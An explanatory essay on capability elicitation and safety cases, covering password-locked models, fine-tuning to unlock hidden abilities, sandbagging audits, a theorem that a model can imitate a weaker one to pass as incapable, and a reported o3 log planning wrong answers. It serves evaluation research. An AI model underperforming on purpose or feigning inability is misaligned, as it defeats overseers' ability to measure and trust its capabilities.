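Nearly all of the drop in the probability that the model has the capability comes from the first ten failures. The next 990 lower it by only 0.2 points. Because a locked model and an incapable one are both certain to fail, the probability never falls below λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the prior odds that the model is locked rather than incapable.

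The tester has to change the conditions to get below that floor. Suppose extra training unlocks 90% of locked models. If the model still fails ten trials after this training, the chance that it was capable falls from 9% to about 1%.

### A few examples restore the ability

The most effective change was fine-tuning, meaning training the model a little further on worked answers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about the experiments, Krasheninnikov (2024) reports that eight examples restored most of the lost performance on MATH. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough. The multiple-choice exams needed a few hundred examples, probably because each answer is only one letter and gives the model much less to learn from.

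The recovery also extended to subjects that the training examples didn't cover. Even when each subject had its own password, training on algebra restored the model's ability in geometry, and training on programming helped with mathematics.

The training probably brought out an old ability rather than teaching a new one, since eight worked solutions seem far too few to teach contest mathematics. Pythia-1B, the weak model that the locked one imitated on MATH, provides an imperfect control. It had itself trained on a stronger model's answers to about 1,250 of the problems and was still very bad at them, though it is also a much smaller model than the locked one.

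The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, the locked model performed better than Llama 7B but often far worse than it did with the password. They point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used an earlier Claude's answers as examples. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, even good examples left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.

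Testers who lack good examples but can recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning. It often recovered most of the ability, but only if the locked model sometimes answered correctly. It failed to unlock one model that produced essentially random text without the password, even though a run could draw about 32,000 answers. Fine-tuning on worked answers still unlocked that model, though it took slightly more examples.

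### Later attempts at unlocking

Later studies support the case for fine-tuning but also show that results depend on the lock. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, which were harder to unlock. The tests included multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction and programming tasks. Many methods worked on the multiple-choice questions, especially in combination. On the programming tasks, only fine-tuning and training against refusals recovered the circuit-broken models' abilities. For testers who can't train the model, Hofstätter and colleagues recommend combining several prompting methods.

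Prompting failed completely on the 2024 mathematics model but worked on the newer password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. A member of the 2024 team, commenting on the later paper, thought its models were much less firmly locked. If so, prompting worked there mainly because the locks were weaker, and a tester who faces an unknown lock can't count on prompting.

Andrew Mack has since raised the 2024 model's MATH score from 3% to 23% by changing its internal activity. This recovers a little under half as much performance as the password does.

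*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which a team of testers examined ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Training again worked well, but the paper warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals. It also gives no statistical guarantees, because ten models are too few. Even if a method unlocked ten out of ten locked models, the result would show, at 95% confidence, only that it works on at least 74% of similar models. A study of this size therefore could not establish the 90% used in the calculation above.

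Roger and Greenblatt have similar reservations about their own results. They take the results as evidence that bringing out hidden abilities is fairly easy when humans can check the answers. But their locked models had learned from examples of good answers, and a model that underperforms for its own reasons may not have. Such a model might also respond differently to the extra training.

### Abilities that nobody asked for

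An ability can also stay hidden without any lock. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) examined whether language models solve problems by miracle, magic or unexplained coincidence. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote 100 responses, half of them short stories and half practical advice. None of the 300 responses contained such a solution. When asked directly for examples, the models supplied them in 83%, 87% and 80% of trials, respectively, with 30 trials per model.

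The paper gives a 95% upper limit of 1.2% on the rate of unprompted miracles. But the 300 responses came from 20 prompts, with five runs per model. If repeated runs always agreed, there would be only 60 independent trials and the limit would be about 6%. Shigemura also judged every response alone and counted unclear cases as having no miracle, which makes a count of zero more likely.

Shigemura describes the result as suppression of learned content, but it has a more ordinary explanation. One prompt asked what could help someone who is struggling to meet a deadline, and even a person who knows many miracle stories wouldn't suggest a miracle. The absence of coincidences from 150 stories is more surprising. The direct requests also asked the models to list examples, which is easier than building a story around one. The models' answers show that they know about such solutions, but not that they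 can use them well.

Still, a tester who wanted to know whether the models could name a miraculous solution would learn far more by asking directly once than by sending another thousand pleas for help with a deadline.

### Can tests set an upper limit?

Testers can always ask more directly, use better tools or train the model further, so it is unclear when they can conclude that an ability is missing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out the model's best performance.

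Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which initially exploited only 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave it better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several.

This shows that a score can be far too low, which is a serious problem for anyone setting a safety threshold. It is weaker evidence that a claim of absence can be wrong, because a 5% success rate on a task that is hard to pass by luck already shows the model has some ability. A better example would be a thorough test with no successes, followed by success with a new method.

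Barnett and Thiergart do allow for one kind of upper limit. If testers are reliably better than attackers at finding dangerous uses for a model, the testers' failure is evidence that attackers will fail too. Testers can have advantages, such as being able to fine-tune the model, but they lose these if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think that current tests fall well short of this standard. They see no equivalent for an AI system acting on its own, which might use its abilities better than any tester could.

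Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, offers a mathematical version of the argument. It treats every tester and every model as an agent that sorts possible inputs into groups it can't tell apart. This sorting is called a partition. An agent's answer to an input s depends only on what the agent perceives:

answer(s) = E(P(s))

P turns the input into a perception, and E turns the perception into an answer. If two inputs produce the same perception, they must produce the same answer.

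Suppose a music teacher can hear a difference of a semitone but nothing smaller. She plays a note, and a student passes by singing back any note that sounds the same to her. Mahran calls this an echo test. A student who can't tell C from C sharp has to sing the same note for both, so he will fail one of them. A student whose hearing is at least as good as the teacher's can pass every time, provided he can sing. The teacher learns from a pass that the student can hear semitones, but not whether he can hear quarter-tones, so the test gives a lower limit on his hearing but no upper limit.

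A failure doesn't show an upper limit on a student's ability either, unless the student is trying. A student with excellent hearing could sing exactly like one with poor hearing, and the teacher couldn't tell them apart from their singing. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can't show that a model lacks an ability unless the model cooperates, and that a safety argument based only on such tests has to assume it does.

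The conclusion follows from simple mathematics, but it is narrower than it may seem. It concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. The result is also only that a perfect imitation of a weaker model is possible. The imitator would have to know how the tester perceives things, and Mahran leaves open whether it could work out which answers to give.

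The theorem explains why the probability in the earlier table stops falling at 9%. It doesn't determine whether 10% of capable models are locked or one in a thousand, in which case the probability would fall to 0.1%. Ecologists face the same problem with animals that are almost impossible to catch, because they can only set an upper limit on the population by making an assumption.

The theorem is also consistent with the success of fine-tuning. Mahran counts a model as a new agent once training has changed its weights. By that definition, training on the eight mathematics examples produced a slightly different model that no longer imitated a weak one, rather than exposing the locked model. Testers can still conclude that the original model could do the mathematics if they have good reason to think that eight examples couldn't have taught it.

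### A limited claim of absence

Other researchers are more willing to speak of upper limits. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that gives an upper bound on how well a model might do at a given task. Showing whether any real procedure meets that definition takes an argument as well as a test score.

Engineers make such arguments in safety cases, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that a safety case is an argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For AI, the simplest kind is the inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a claim that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

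In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) developed an inability argument for cyberattacks. They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into smaller claims that tests can support.

One of these pieces is the claim that the model can't help a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can. Nobody can safely test this on a real power grid, so the testers use hacking puzzles as a proxy. They measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on the puzzles, set a pass mark, and check that the model stays below it. The claim then depends on several premises.

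| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The testers have considered the easiest ways to cause harm | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| A model that fails the puzzles would also fail at real attacks | Testers may choose puzzles that the model is bad at |
| The pass mark reflects the skill of real attackers | Volunteers in an experiment may try less hard than criminals |
| The testers got the model's best performance | Attackers may have better training data or later invent better tools |
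| The model did not underperform on purpose | Fine-tuning may fail to bring out the ability |

For the fourth premise, Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until gains become small and no known method promises a large improvement. They also suggest a pass mark cautious enough that somewhat better elicitation after release wouldn't make the model dangerous. The experiments with Llama 7B's answers suggest this caution is necessary, since better examples brought out much more of the same model's ability.

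More trials reduce uncertainty only about the puzzle score. Suppose the pass mark is 30% and the model solves 15 of 100 different puzzles. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 24%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the failing score. If the tester is 95% sure of each of the five premises and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 77%. To be 95% sure of all five, the tester would need about 99% confidence in each. Goemans and colleagues treat the claims as true or false, but suggest attaching probabilities in future versions.

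They also leave some claims without evidence, including the assumption that inadequate effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might miss an ability. Stating this assumption is useful because a critic can propose another reason. A bare statement that the model "lacks the capability" gives a critic much less to check.

Two parts of the template are now less convincing. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that leading models could sandbag, but that is harder to assume given the log in which o3 planned to answer questions wrongly. A cyber inability argument is also no longer plausible for the strongest models, because GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably take over AISI's hardest simulated network. The template could still be useful for weaker models or other dangers.

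### How far the two sides agree

The limited claim and the theorem are compatible. Mahran says that an inability argument based on behaviour has to assume a cooperating model, and the template includes that assumption as a premise. The template's evidence for this premise comes from fine-tuning, which changes the model instead of just asking it more questions. Barnett and Thiergart's exception for misuse is also close to what the template is meant to establish, since it compares what testers can get from a model with what a particular kind of attacker could get.

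Such a claim holds only for the stated attacker and type of access. A non-expert who can only prompt a model is much less dangerous than a government that has the weights and can fine-tune them. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, which deliberately excludes abilities that can be reached only by fine-tuning. An inability argument for a model with public weights would have to cover those abilities too.

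The main disagreement is over how much confidence fine-tuning can justify. For tasks that people can demonstrate, the evidence is fairly good. If a model trained on strong examples still fails on new problems of the same kind, it is much less likely to have a hidden ability. For tasks that people can check but not demonstrate, reinforcement learning helps if the model succeeds often enough to learn from. If people can neither demonstrate a task nor recognise success at it, as might happen with an entirely new method of attack, testers have no examples to train on and no successes they can reward.
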